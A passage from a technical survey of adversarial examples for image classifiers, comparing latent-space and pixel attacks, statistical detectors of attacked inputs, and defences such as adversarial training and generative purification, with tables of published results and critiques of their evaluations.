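The last two rows measure the shift from the shrunken code. At t = 0.5, shrinking alone moves a typical code by 0.106 on the scaled measure, slightly more than the radius of 0.1 in the CelebA and LSUN attacks.

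Even after the units are converted, a latent radius does not correspond to a fixed pixel radius. On CelebA, fooling the noise-trained classifier took pixel changes three and a half times larger than fooling the other classifier, but slightly smaller latent shifts. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that those shifts changed the decoded image more, which suggests that the two classifiers fail in different latent directions.

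A higher success rate for a latent attack than for a pixel attack does not show that on-manifold examples are more dangerous, because a larger latent radius could reverse or exaggerate the ranking. The eigenspace attack avoids this problem by measuring both kinds of shift in pixels, but its flat subspace is a cruder model of the data than a neural decoder. A fairer comparison using a neural decoder would measure how far each decoded image moves from its own unshifted reconstruction, and compare attacks that move it equally far.

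### Imperfect generators and changed labels

A classifier that mislabels a decoded image may be making a mistake it would also make on real data, or it may be responding to an artefact. Stutz and colleagues could compare a learned decoder directly with the true one on FONTS, where the learned decoder worked almost as well for training. The harder datasets have no true decoder to compare with. On Fashion-MNIST the training benefit disappeared, which suggests that many of the generated images did not represent errors on real clothing.

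The true label is uncertain for a related reason. A generator trained only on male faces, for example, can still produce a face that many people would call female. The label then reflects which generator the attacker used, and a classifier's prediction of "female" may be correct.

Stutz and colleagues also trained a single VAE-GAN on all classes together, rather than using class-specific generators. They cut the latent radius to 0.1 per coordinate to keep labels from changing, but some images still changed class. On both FONTS and EMNIST, training on these images gave slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. The relationship between clean accuracy and latent robustness remained even though some of the supposed adversarial examples had changed class, so finding it with another generator is not evidence that the generator's labels are correct.

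## Tests of whether generated adversarial inputs can be told from clean data

A defender who can recognise adversarial inputs can reject them without knowing their true labels. This only works if adversarial inputs follow a noticeably different distribution from clean ones. Most tests for such a difference have used pixel attacks, and their results apply only partly to inputs generated by a decoder.

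### The low-density hypothesis

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-density regions of the training distribution, regardless of the attack or targeted classifier. A classifier sees few training images from these regions, so its predictions there are unreliable. This could also explain why one adversarial image often fools several classifiers trained on the same data.

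To measure density, they used PixelCNN, a generative model with no latent code. It goes through the image row by row and predicts each colour value from the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a likelihood for the whole image:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Four gradient-based methods were used to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92% accurate, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. People could barely see the changes, but a PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images assigned systematically lower likelihoods to the attacked images, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

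For the actual test, Song and colleagues rank an input's likelihood among those of N training images:

p-value = (1 + number of training images no more likely than the input) / (N + 1)

A clean input is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values of clean inputs should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and those of the clean test images nearly were. The p-values of adversarial images deviated clearly from uniform, most strongly for the attacks that made larger changes.

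Ranking images by likelihood is more informative than comparing the raw likelihoods, which are reported to be several orders of magnitude lower for adversarial images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a thousandfold drop in likelihood is about 0.003 bits per value. Whether that drop is large depends on how much likelihood varies among clean images.

Random noise also pushed images into low-density regions but reduced accuracy less. Low density therefore cannot by itself explain the misclassifications, and a defender who used this test would reject noisy images that the classifier labels correctly. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that many neural networks share, but their evidence shows only that small pixel changes, adversarial or not, make an image unlikely under PixelCNN.

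### Inputs that are too typical

Mean coding removes variance, so its outputs can be *more* likely than real data. The four-dimensional linear example makes this concrete. Let

Q = Σ vᵢ² / λᵢ

where vᵢ is the input's deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the clean variance there. A high Q means a low likelihood. A one-sided test that flags the least likely 5% of clean inputs uses the threshold Q > 9.49. A two-sided test with the same false-alarm rate flags Q > 11.14 and Q < 0.48. The table gives the results for the likelihood attack with penalty L = 10, calculated from the Gaussian model.

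| Inputs | Average Q | Flagged by one-sided test | Flagged by two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.00 | 5% | 5% |
| Mean coding, no latent shift | 0.60 | 0.004% | 62% |
| Mean coding, attacked | 0.70 | 0.015% | 59% |
| Encoder and decoder sampled, attacked | 4.21 | 6% | 5% |

The one-sided test flags attacked, mean-coded inputs over 300 times less often than clean ones. The two-sided test flags most of them, but it detects the mean coding rather than the attack. It flags unattacked reconstructions slightly more often than attacked ones, because the attack restores some of the variance that mean coding removed. If the attacker samples from both the encoder and the decoder, neither test does much better than chance.

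The two tests differ much more in higher dimensions. For 784-pixel data and a 20-dimensional code, Q averages 784 for clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 40, but less than 20 for unattacked mean-coded inputs. The one-sided test would therefore miss essentially all of the mean-coded inputs, while the two-sided test would flag them all.

Comparing variances over a batch also works well against mean coding. In the four-dimensional example, the variance in the second direction is about 0.05 for attacked inputs and 1.25 for clean data, so a batch of five is nearly always enough to detect the attack. With the fully sampled attack, the largest change in variance is a 17% increase in the first direction. Even a defender who knew the clean variance exactly would need roughly 600 inputs to detect that increase four times out of five.

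The same problem could easily affect PixelCNN, even though real images aren't Gaussian, because the pixels in a blurry reconstruction are easy to predict from their neighbours. An image more likely than every training image would get a p-value of 1, the least suspicious result possible under the test. Song and colleagues tested only changes made directly to pixels, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

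### Rejection rules from 2018

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built the detector into the classifier. Their model estimates log p(x, y) for each label y, using a VAE that takes the label into account, and predicts the label with the highest value. They then propose three reasons to reject an input:

- −log p(x) is too high, which means that the input is unlikely under any label.
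- −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y.
- The output probabilities differ too much from their average for that class.

Each threshold is the mean on clean training data plus a multiple of the standard deviation. All the likelihood thresholds are one-sided, so mean-coded inputs could pass them. In a footnote, Li and colleagues mention evidence that generative models miss some outliers and suggest also rejecting inputs that are too likely, but leave this to future work.

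The argument for the rule based on the predicted label is that if a generative model with correct densities labels an adversarial picture of a cat "dog", either the picture is ambiguous or its likelihood as a dog is unusually low. An attacker therefore needs a cat picture for which the model's densities are wrong. A separate density model doesn't have this advantage, because it can correctly assign high likelihood to a realistic cat that another network misclassifies.

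Li and colleagues report that their detectors worked against many attacks, but in the main tests the attacker did not know about the detector. The approach also greatly reduced accuracy on harder data. Two of their fully generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate on clean CIFAR-10, so they ran the fully generative tests on a smaller task, distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs.

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) gives each class its own Gaussian in the latent space of a VAE. The model assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearest to the input's latent code. It rejects the input if the code is too far from that mean, or if the decoded image is too different from the input. A pixel attack that moves a picture of a 2 into the cluster for 6 should fail the reconstruction check, because the decoder will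 produce a 6.

These rules rejected 1.81% of clean MNIST test images and left an error rate of 0.22%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they rejected 2.62% and left an error rate of 4.58%. Ghosh and colleagues then attacked the model with full knowledge of its encoder, decoder and thresholds. They took 100 images from each of the ten classes in both datasets and targeted every other class, for 9,000 attempts per dataset. The model either rejected the resulting images or classified them correctly.

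This test is stricter than an attack on the classifier alone, but Ghosh and colleagues designed the attack themselves, and it changed pixels. An image produced by a similar decoder would probably have an unusually low reconstruction error and pass the check on that error, but the attacker would still need the encoder to place the image near the wrong class mean.

Researchers' evaluations of their own defenses have been unreliable in this field. PixelDefend also included a purification step, which moves an image towards higher density before classifying it, and its designers considered an attack through the whole pipeline impractical. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) carried out such an attack and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. Their result discredits the purifier, but it does not show whether the images that were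 misclassified despite it had low density.

### Comparing a batch with clean data

A defender who waits for several inputs can test the whole batch at once and pick up differences too small to see in a single input. The usual two-sample test with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works as follows:

1. The defender keeps a reference set of clean inputs x and collects a batch of incoming inputs y.
2. A kernel k(a, b) gives the similarity of any two inputs. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/2s²) is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for inputs much farther apart than the width s.
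3. The defender estimates MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y), which compares similarities within each set with similarities across the two. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average.
4. The defender pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the defender flags the batch.

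The shuffling keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The test's power is the share of adversarial batches it flags. Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how similar the content of two images is, so recent detectors usually apply the kernel to features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a large enough batch will reveal any difference. But in small batches, MMD is much more sensitive to changes in the mean than to changes in the variance. If the clean data are standard normal in one dimension and s = 1, moving the mean by half a standard deviation gives MMD² = 0.047, halving the variance gives 0.020, and increasing the variance by 17%, as in the linear example, gives 0.0012.

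Mixing adversarial inputs with clean ones also weakens the test. If a share p of the inputs is adversarial, MMD² is multiplied by p², so at a share of 20% it falls to 4% of its original value.

### A defence that relies on the discrepancy

In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) use MMD to decide which batches to denoise. Their kernel multiplies a Gaussian kernel by a term that depends on the similarity of the classifier's features. They tune it to separate clean images from the adversarial examples of one attack, then test it on other attacks. Batches below a fixed MMD threshold go straight to the classifier, and the rest first pass through a denoising network.

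The table gives the accuracy of the whole defence against attacks that take both the detector and the denoiser into account.

| Data and pixel radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy among the compared defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 94.16% | 67.53% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 94.16% | 84.38% | 83.59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.61% | 53.85% | 42.15% |

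The advantage for the Euclidean attack is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. These figures are not detection rates, since an undetected image can still be classified correctly and the denoiser can fail on a detected one. DDAD needs batches of about 100 to be stable, and it treats every image in a batch the same way. As the share of adversarial images in a batch rose from zero to about 30%, overall accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80%, because the detector often classified the whole batch as clean.

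Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an attacker should struggle to evade such a test. If the perturbations do not change the true labels, then

error on adversarial data ≤ error on clean data + d₁

where d₁ measures the difference between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 2. An attacker who made the distributions identical would gain nothing.

The inequality is correct, but it protects the defender less than it appears to. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of clean inputs wrong, and an attacker finds some of those inputs and submits nothing else. The error rate is then 100%, which is within the bound because d₁ = 1.98. Each input is still clean data, so its likelihood need not be unusual. A batch test could detect the selection only if the errors cluster in the features that the kernel compares. On-manifold adversarial examples raise the same problem.

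### Comparing the spread of features

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, deal with MMD's weak response to variance by adding a statistic for it. With a Gaussian kernel, their measure of spread is

V = 1 − E k(y, y′)

so a batch of very similar inputs has a low V. The statistic is the squared difference between V for the clean reference set and V for the batch, which means that it responds to too little spread as well as too much.

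USAD combines this with a test of how inputs respond to noise. The defender adds random noise to each image several times, records how the classifier's features vary, and uses MMD to compare this variation with that of clean images. The reasoning is that adversarial examples tend to lie near a decision boundary, where features should be less stable.

The table shows test power against attacks of radius 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Every image in the batch is adversarial. SAMMD and MMD-DUAL are earlier MMD tests. The adaptive attack is designed both to fool the classifier and to keep the detector's statistic low.

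| Detector | PGD, batch of 10 | Adaptive, batch of 10 | PGD, batch of 50 | Adaptive, batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | not reported | 83.2% | not reported |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | not reported | 100% | not reported |
| Spread only | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The spread test detects ordinary PGD perfectly but loses most of its power in small batches once the attacker takes it into account. The combined test is far more robust than either part alone. This may be because satisfying both tests is inherently difficult, or only because the combined statistic is harder to optimise against, in which case a better attack would weaken the test further.

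When ten of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, the spread test flagged 77.8% of the batches and USAD flagged 35.0%. The four MMD tests flagged between 5% and 10%, barely more than their false-alarm rate.

### What the batch tests might find in latent attacks

The main experiments for DDAD and USAD use pixel attacks that limit the size of the change, and none include a latent-space attack. DDAD's theory also assumes such a limit. How either would perform on decoded images therefore has to be inferred.

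USAD might well flag a batch of VAE reconstructions even when their latent codes have not been shifted, since blur could change the spread of the features. Zhou, Tian and colleagues themselves note that harmless changes in the data can trigger the test. A control run on unshifted reconstructions would show whether the test was detecting the attack or only the effects of reconstruction.

The noise-response test is more likely to detect the shift, at least for attacks that stop as soon as the predicted label changes and so leave their images near a decision boundary. MMD is the better choice against the linear attack that aims for misclassification, which moves a class without spreading it, but the batch would have to be large. With the earlier settings and sampled coding, this attack moves the class by 0.17 in a direction where the class has a standard deviation of 2. Even a test of that direction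 alone would need about 1,000 inputs from the class to detect the move 80% of the time.

### Attacks that resemble clean data

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) found in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that attackers can match the statistics of clean data well enough to reduce five published detectors to near-chance performance, including three originally presented as secure against adaptive attacks. This weakens the argument that evasion and misclassification are incompatible. An attacker only has to match what the detector measures, which is much less than the full distribution.

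A detection rate against an attacker who ignores the detector is therefore little evidence of security. A useful evaluation would give the attacker full knowledge of the detector and report how often an input both fools the classifier and escapes detection. For latent attacks, it should also vary the coding. In the linear example, switching from mean coding to full sampling cuts the two-sided test's detection rate from 59% to 5%, even though the attacker does not optimise against the detector.

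Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, examined the adversarial codes themselves. They started Stable Diffusion from 200 random noise codes with the prompt "a photo of a cat", then adjusted each code to try to make a detector of AI-generated images label the output real. They succeeded for 164 codes. Adjusting the code can't change the true label, because the image is AI-generated whatever it shows.

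They then plotted the original and adversarial codes with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours together. The two sets were intermingled, which they interpret as evidence that the adversarial codes do not occupy a special region.

The t-SNE plot is weak evidence for this. Each code has 16,384 coordinates, so two random codes are typically about 181 units apart. If an attack moves a code by much less than that, the adversarial code stays closest to its own starting point, and the plot will show clean and adversarial codes mixed together. For example, if every adversarial code had moved five units in the same direction, the plot would probably show no separation. Measuring the codes along that direction would still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because random codes have a standard deviation of only 1 there.

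The image measurements reported by Zhou, He and colleagues suggest a detectable difference between original and adversarial images. CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, averaged 28.05 for the original images and 28.18 for the adversarial ones, with standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.96. The researchers reasonably conclude that image quality did not suffer, but with the 6,000 pairs of images they report, the gap between the averages is about eight standard errors. The difference in spread is easier to detect. If the scores are roughly normal, a variance test comparing around 200 adversarial images with a large reference set of unattacked ones would detect it 80% of the time.

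## Defences trained on, or built from, generative models

A defender who cannot reliably detect adversarial inputs can try to classify them correctly instead. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the training images and trains the classifier to label the results correctly. In purification, the defender leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to clean each input before it is classified. How well either defence works depends on where the attacked inputs lie, and can again be calculated exactly for the linear Gaussian model.

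### What a defender fits to attacked data

In the linear model, training means estimating a mean and a covariance. The attacker shifts inputs to make them unlikely under the current estimate, the defender refits to the shifted inputs, and the attacker responds. Theorems 5.3 and 5.4 of Xiao and colleagues describe where this process settles. The fitted mean is still μ. In each kept direction, the fitted variance s must equal the variance of inputs that the attacker has shifted to look unlikely under s itself:

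s = λ′ [ 1 + (λ − σ²)/(Ls − λ + σ²) ]²

Here λ is the clean variance, λ′ the variance after coding without an attack, and L the price of a latent shift. The equation is quadratic in √s, and its solution is

s = ¼ [ √λ′ + √(λ′ + 4(λ − σ²)/L) ]²

In the discarded directions, the fitted variance is simply λ′.

If the data lie exactly in a subspace, then σ² = 0 and λ′ = λ, and latent adversarial training inflates every kept variance by the same factor:

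½ + 1/L + √(¼ + 1/L)

At L = 10 this is 1.19. The attack on a model fitted to clean data inflates the variances slightly more, by a factor of 1.23, because with a fixed penalty on shifts the attacker makes larger ones against a less spread-out model.

Multiplying Σ by a common factor, here 1.19, doesn't change the predicted labels, because the classifier uses only the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x. In this case, latent adversarial training therefore makes the model less confident but doesn't correct any predictions. This is an inference from the theorem, and it makes sense because the linear model's classifier was already optimal.

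Training on attacks along the eigenvectors, without a decoder, does change the classifier. The inflation factor is now

½ + 1/(L₂λ) + √(¼ + 1/(L₂λ))

where L₂ is the price of a shift in input space. When the attacker may use all d directions, this is ordinary adversarial training. The table gives the result for L₂ = 10.

| Clean variance λ | Inflation factor | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 4.20 |
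| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 2.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 13.7 | 0.14 |

As λ shrinks towards zero, the fitted variance approaches 1/L₂, so the defender treats every direction as if it had at least that much variance. Suppose the class means are equally far apart along a direction with variance 4 and one with variance 0.1. The clean classifier weights the second direction 40 times as heavily as the first, while the adversarially trained classifier weights it only 16 times as heavily. Since the clean weights were optimal, the adversarially trained classifier loses some accuracy on clean data.

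The choice between sampled and mean coding can affect the fitted model more than the attack does. In the earlier four-dimensional example with L = 10, training on attacked inputs generated with sampled coding gives fitted variances of 4.58, 1.30, 1 and 1, close to the clean values of 4, 1.25, 1 and 1. With mean coding, the fitted variances are 2.82, 0.09, 0 and 0. A model with zero variance in two directions assigns zero density to almost every clean input, so a defender who uses mean coding would also need clean inputs in the training set.

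Both theorems solve a modified problem that limits the *average* size of the shift, whereas real adversarial training limits each shift separately. For a single code coordinate with σ² = 0 and L = 10, the root-mean-square shift is 0.092. Limiting each shift to that size would inflate the variance by 1.15 instead of 1.19.

### Eigenvalues of attacked images

Xiao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks by attacking MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They used pixel attacks on a PGD-trained network and latent attacks on a network trained on latent attacks. They then compared the eigenvalues of both sets of attacked images with those of the clean images, in plots without printed values. The latent attacks raised the ten largest eigenvalues but not the smallest ones, while the pixel attacks did the reverse. Plots for individual classes showed the same pattern.

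The result for the small eigenvalues is weak support for the theory, because random noise would produce it too. Changing each pixel at random by ±0.3, the MNIST radius, would add 0.09 to the variance in every direction if the pixels could move freely. This is a large relative increase where the clean variance is close to zero and a small one elsewhere. The increase in the top eigenvalues is more informative. Mean coding reduces variance in the linear model, so the increase is more likely to come from the latent shift than from the reconstruction.

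These are also measurements of the images a defender trains on, and a neural classifier doesn't have to fit their covariance.

### Each defence fails against the other attack

The next table gives the accuracy Xiao and colleagues measured for four training methods. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD. "Latent training" uses latent PGD, and "joint" uses both kinds of adversarial example.

| Data | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Latent FGSM | Latent PGD |
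|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 47.38% | 3.92% | 42.37% | 10.74% |
| | PGD | 98.73% | 96.50% | 95.51% | 52.17% | 15.53% |
| | Latent | 98.63% | 20.63% | 2.11% | 99.66% | 96.78% |
| | Joint | 98.45% | 97.31% | 95.70% | 99.27% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 15.08% | 5.39% | 7.07% | 3.41% |
| | PGD | 80.72% | 56.42% | 50.18% | 14.27% | 8.51% |
| | Latent | 78.93% | 10.64% | 3.21% | 40.18% | 26.66% |
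| | Joint | 79.21% | 50.19% | 49.77% | 42.87% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26% | 9.13% | 7.31% | 1.67% | 0.34% |
| | PGD | 50.85% | 31.49% | 27.27% | 6.41% | 4.18% |
| | Latent | 45.21% | 3.45% | 1.21% | 12.45% | 10.75% |
| | Joint | 48.34% | 30.81% | 25.55% | 12.01% | 10.12% |

A network trained against one kind of attack has almost no defence against the other. Training against both sacrifices little robustness to either, and on CIFAR-10 it protects slightly better against latent PGD than latent training alone.

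The latent-trained MNIST network classified images attacked with latent FGSM more accurately than clean ones (99.66% against 98.63%). The decoder receives the true label as an input, so a likely reason is that even its attacked images contain clues to their class that real digits lack. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from the network learning to use those clues.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that latent attacks succeed more often than pixel attacks. Against ordinary networks, this is true on CIFAR-10 (3.41% accuracy remaining after the latent attack, 5.39% after the pixel attack) and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST (10.74% and 3.92%) or their ImageNet task (0.26% after latent PGD, 0% after ordinary PGD). When a network has been trained on one of the two attacks, the other is far stronger against it, so these comparisons mainly reflect which attack the defender prepared for.

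The paper has no control run with Δz = 0, so its CIFAR results also include the effect of blurry reconstructions. Blur alone can't explain them, since it would hardly push accuracy on ten classes below the 10% expected from guessing. But it may explain why latent training cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, whereas Stutz and colleagues had found gains with better generators.

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on attacks restricted to some of the eigenvectors. On CIFAR-10, attacks along the top 100 eigenvectors gave the best clean accuracy, 96.17%. They list 92.14% for ordinary training and 95.71% for full adversarial training, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. If those two numbers were swapped by mistake, the gain over ordinary training is about half a point rather than four. On CIFAR-100, the same method only matched ordinary training.

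### Images that lie exactly on the generator's surface

The ImageNet results that Xiao and colleagues report come from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020), which uses a much smaller task than full ImageNet. Lin and colleagues selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad classes and trained StyleGAN, a type of GAN, on the training set. They then searched for the latent code that best reproduced each photograph and replaced the photograph with the decoded image.

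This makes the clean data and the base distribution identical. Every clean image is already an unshifted output of the generator, so any loss of accuracy under a latent attack comes from the latent shift. On these images, latent PGD cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.72% to 0.26% while moving each code coordinate by at most 0.02. The paper reports no human check that the attacked images keep their labels.

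Dual manifold adversarial training minimises the sum of two losses for each image, one under a pixel attack and one under a latent attack:

max L( f(g(w) + δ), y ) + max L( f(g(w + Δw)), y )

Here w is StyleGAN's latent code for the image, g is its decoder, δ is a pixel change of at most 4/255, and Δw is the latent shift. The training attacks take five steps, and the PGD attacks used in testing take 50. The fog attack adds an optimised fog-like pattern. None of the networks was trained on the fog or Euclidean attacks.

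| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Latent PGD | Fog | Euclidean | Real photographs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 2.59% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 1.70% | 67.21% |
| PGD | 73.31% | 48.02% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 41.98% | 71.08% |
| Latent FGSM | 80.77% | 17.15% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 11.12% | 2.27% | 79.15% |
| Latent PGD | 78.10% | 21.68% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 5.92% | 73.88% |
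| Dual | 77.96% | 49.12% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.36% | 74.72% |

(Xiao and colleagues give 0.03% for the latent-PGD network under PGD. That figure belongs to the latent-FGSM network, and the correct one is 0.25%.)

Latent training raised clean accuracy here, unlike on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that training on decoded images helps when the decoder reproduces the test distribution and hurts when it blurs the images.

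The dual method scored over 13 points higher than PGD training against latent PGD and one point lower against pixel PGD. When Lin and colleagues counted an image as correct only if it survived FGSM, PGD and a third pixel attack, the dual method scored about two points lower. It scored 1 to 12 points higher on all seven attacks that neither network had seen. However, each of its updates uses two adversarial images, and no control gives PGD training the same amount of extra data, so some of the gain might come from the additional examples rather than from their being on the manifold.

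The result was similar with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Adding the latent term raised accuracy under latent PGD from 8.92% to 26.82% and lowered it under pixel PGD from 46.06% to 42.57%.

The last column of the table gives the networks' results on the original photographs. They had trained only on decoded images, so this measures the change of distribution in the opposite direction. The ordinary network lost 7.5 points, the dual one 3.2, and the one trained on latent FGSM only 1.6. The paper doesn't include a network trained on real photographs, which would be the natural comparison. For one of the unseen attacks, a pixel attack that limits the total change, its figures for all four adversarially trained networks are identical to two decimal places on decoded and real images, which is probably a copying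 error.

### Learning the set of allowed changes

In all these methods the code describes an image. A defender can also train a generator whose code describes a *change* to an image, using pairs of photographs before and after some real disturbance, such as a change of lighting. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) does this with a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives the original image x as well as a code. The set of allowed changes is then everything the decoder can produce from short codes:

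S(x) = { dec(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The defender can run adversarial training over this set or try to prove that the classifier's prediction never changes within it. Because the images in each training pair show the same content, small codes should rarely change the true label. This is harder to ensure when the code describes the whole image.

The paper proves that a set built from a conditional VAE fits the collected data under both a deterministic and a probabilistic measure. For the deterministic measure, if the encoder finds a code of length at most ε for an observed change, and the decoder turns that code into an image within a distance r of the observed one, then S(x) contains that image.

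Such a guarantee is limited by how well the VAE fits the pairs, and it doesn't make a classifier robust. Even if a defender proves that a classifier is correct everywhere in S(x), the real disturbed image may lie a distance r outside the set, so the classifier would also have to tolerate pixel changes of size r around S(x). The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of disturbance that are missing from the data, such as those made by an attacker who uses a different generator.

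Proving robustness over a learned set is also harder than over a pixel ball, because the proof has to cover the decoder as well as the classifier. A chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) covers certified robustness against real-world shifts. Its solver encloses S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid between straight lines and tightens those lines where the proof fails. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10, both much smaller than the tasks modern image generators work on.

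### Moving features towards the decision boundary

In *LADDER*, Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022) choose the latent shift using a linear support vector machine instead of the loss gradient. They fit the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, to the features that a trained classifier feeds to its last layer. They then move each image's features perpendicular to that boundary, and a generator turns the shifted features back into an image for adversarial training.

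This distribution differs from that of latent PGD. A fixed step moves every image of a class in the same direction, so the features shift without spreading, much like the misclassification attack in the linear model. Zhou and colleagues use several step sizes for each image, which adds spread only along that direction. The codes also come from a classifier rather than a generative model's prior, so there is no ready measure of whether a shifted code is typical.

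On MNIST, SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10, they report a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness than with ordinary training or competing methods. They designed the defence for attackers who do not know the classifier's structure or weights, so the result is hard to compare with the tables above, where the attacker can use the classifier's gradients.

### Training against a distribution of attacks

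The density-based attacks multiply a victim term, which favours images the classifier gets wrong, by a distance term, which favours images close to the original. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, turn this into a defence that pushes the two terms apart. Their measure of success is probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations drawn from the distance term that the classifier resists. They prove that

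robustness ≥ 1 − [ log Z − H(p_dis) − KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) ] / γ

where Z is the victim term's normalising constant, H is entropy, and γ is the smallest scaled loss that any misclassified image can have.

The bracket equals c·E[f], the average loss under the distance term multiplied by the victim term's weight c. The theorem is therefore an application of Markov's inequality, which implies that only a few perturbations can have a high loss if the average loss is low. For cross-entropy, the true label of a misclassified image has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 then guarantees about 90% robustness, and an average above 0.69 may guarantee nothing. These values are calculated from the theorem.

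If the method followed the theorem exactly, its weights would cancel out the adversarial part. It samples adversarial images and then weights each one in proportion to exp(−c f), so images with a higher loss count less. Zhang and colleagues prove that with many samples per image, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient under the distance term alone. That is ordinary training on randomly perturbed images, which they note gives almost no robustness against worst-case attacks.

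In practice they draw one sample per image and replace c in the weights with a much smaller number, such as 0.001. The table shows results for a Wide-ResNet-50. The "random" columns give probabilistic robustness at the largest perturbation scale, 0.2. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD | Random | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD | Random |
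|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 76.49% | 46.54% | 79.98% | 49.55% | 24.04% | 58.99% |
| MART | 69.87% | 46.83% | 81.93% | 42.61% | 24.67% | 66.51% |
| Probabilistic, no weights | 79.06% | 31.99% | 79.25% | 50.17% | 16.92% | 63.98% |
| Probabilistic | 78.26% | 31.94% | 82.19% | 49.95% | 17.26% | 67.12% |

The robustness to random perturbations exceeds the clean accuracy, so the measure presumably includes only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the method scores about two points higher than PGD training on this measure but almost 15 points lower under PGD attack, which makes it the worse choice for anyone who expects a deliberate attacker.

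The weights probably did not cause the improvement in the last row. With a factor of 0.001, an image with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an image with a loss of zero, so all images count almost equally. The table does not show how much results vary between runs, and differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues use a Gaussian distance term in pixel space, but the theorem allows any density. A latent-variable model would qualify if the defender sampled its decoder noise. Images decoded without that noise, using only the decoder's mean, lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no density in pixel space. The formula with entropy and KL is undefined for them, but the simpler bound on average loss still holds.

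### Purification by searching for a code

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models. DiffPure, for example, adds random noise to an input, which masks small perturbations, and then uses the model to remove the noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the image.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, search for a code instead. Their method, CMAP, uses a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that turns a noise vector into an image in one step and always gives the same image for the same vector. It works as follows:

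1. Draw several codes from the prior.
2. Adjust them by gradient descent, for 200 steps on CIFAR-10, so that the decoded images resemble the input in pixel values and local structure. A penalty keeps the mean and variance of the codes near those of the prior.
3. Classify every decoded image and take a majority vote.

The table compares CMAP with three diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, using 500 test images and a Wide-ResNet-28. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. The PGD attack averages its gradients over 20 random runs of the defence.

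| | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD, Euclidean 0.5 | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.27% | 48.27% | 64.93% | 82.00% | 83.40% |
| GNSP | 90.40% | 55.87% | 70.40% | 84.80% | 87.47% |
| FreqPure | 93.96% | 45.00% | 70.84% | 85.83% | 88.26% |
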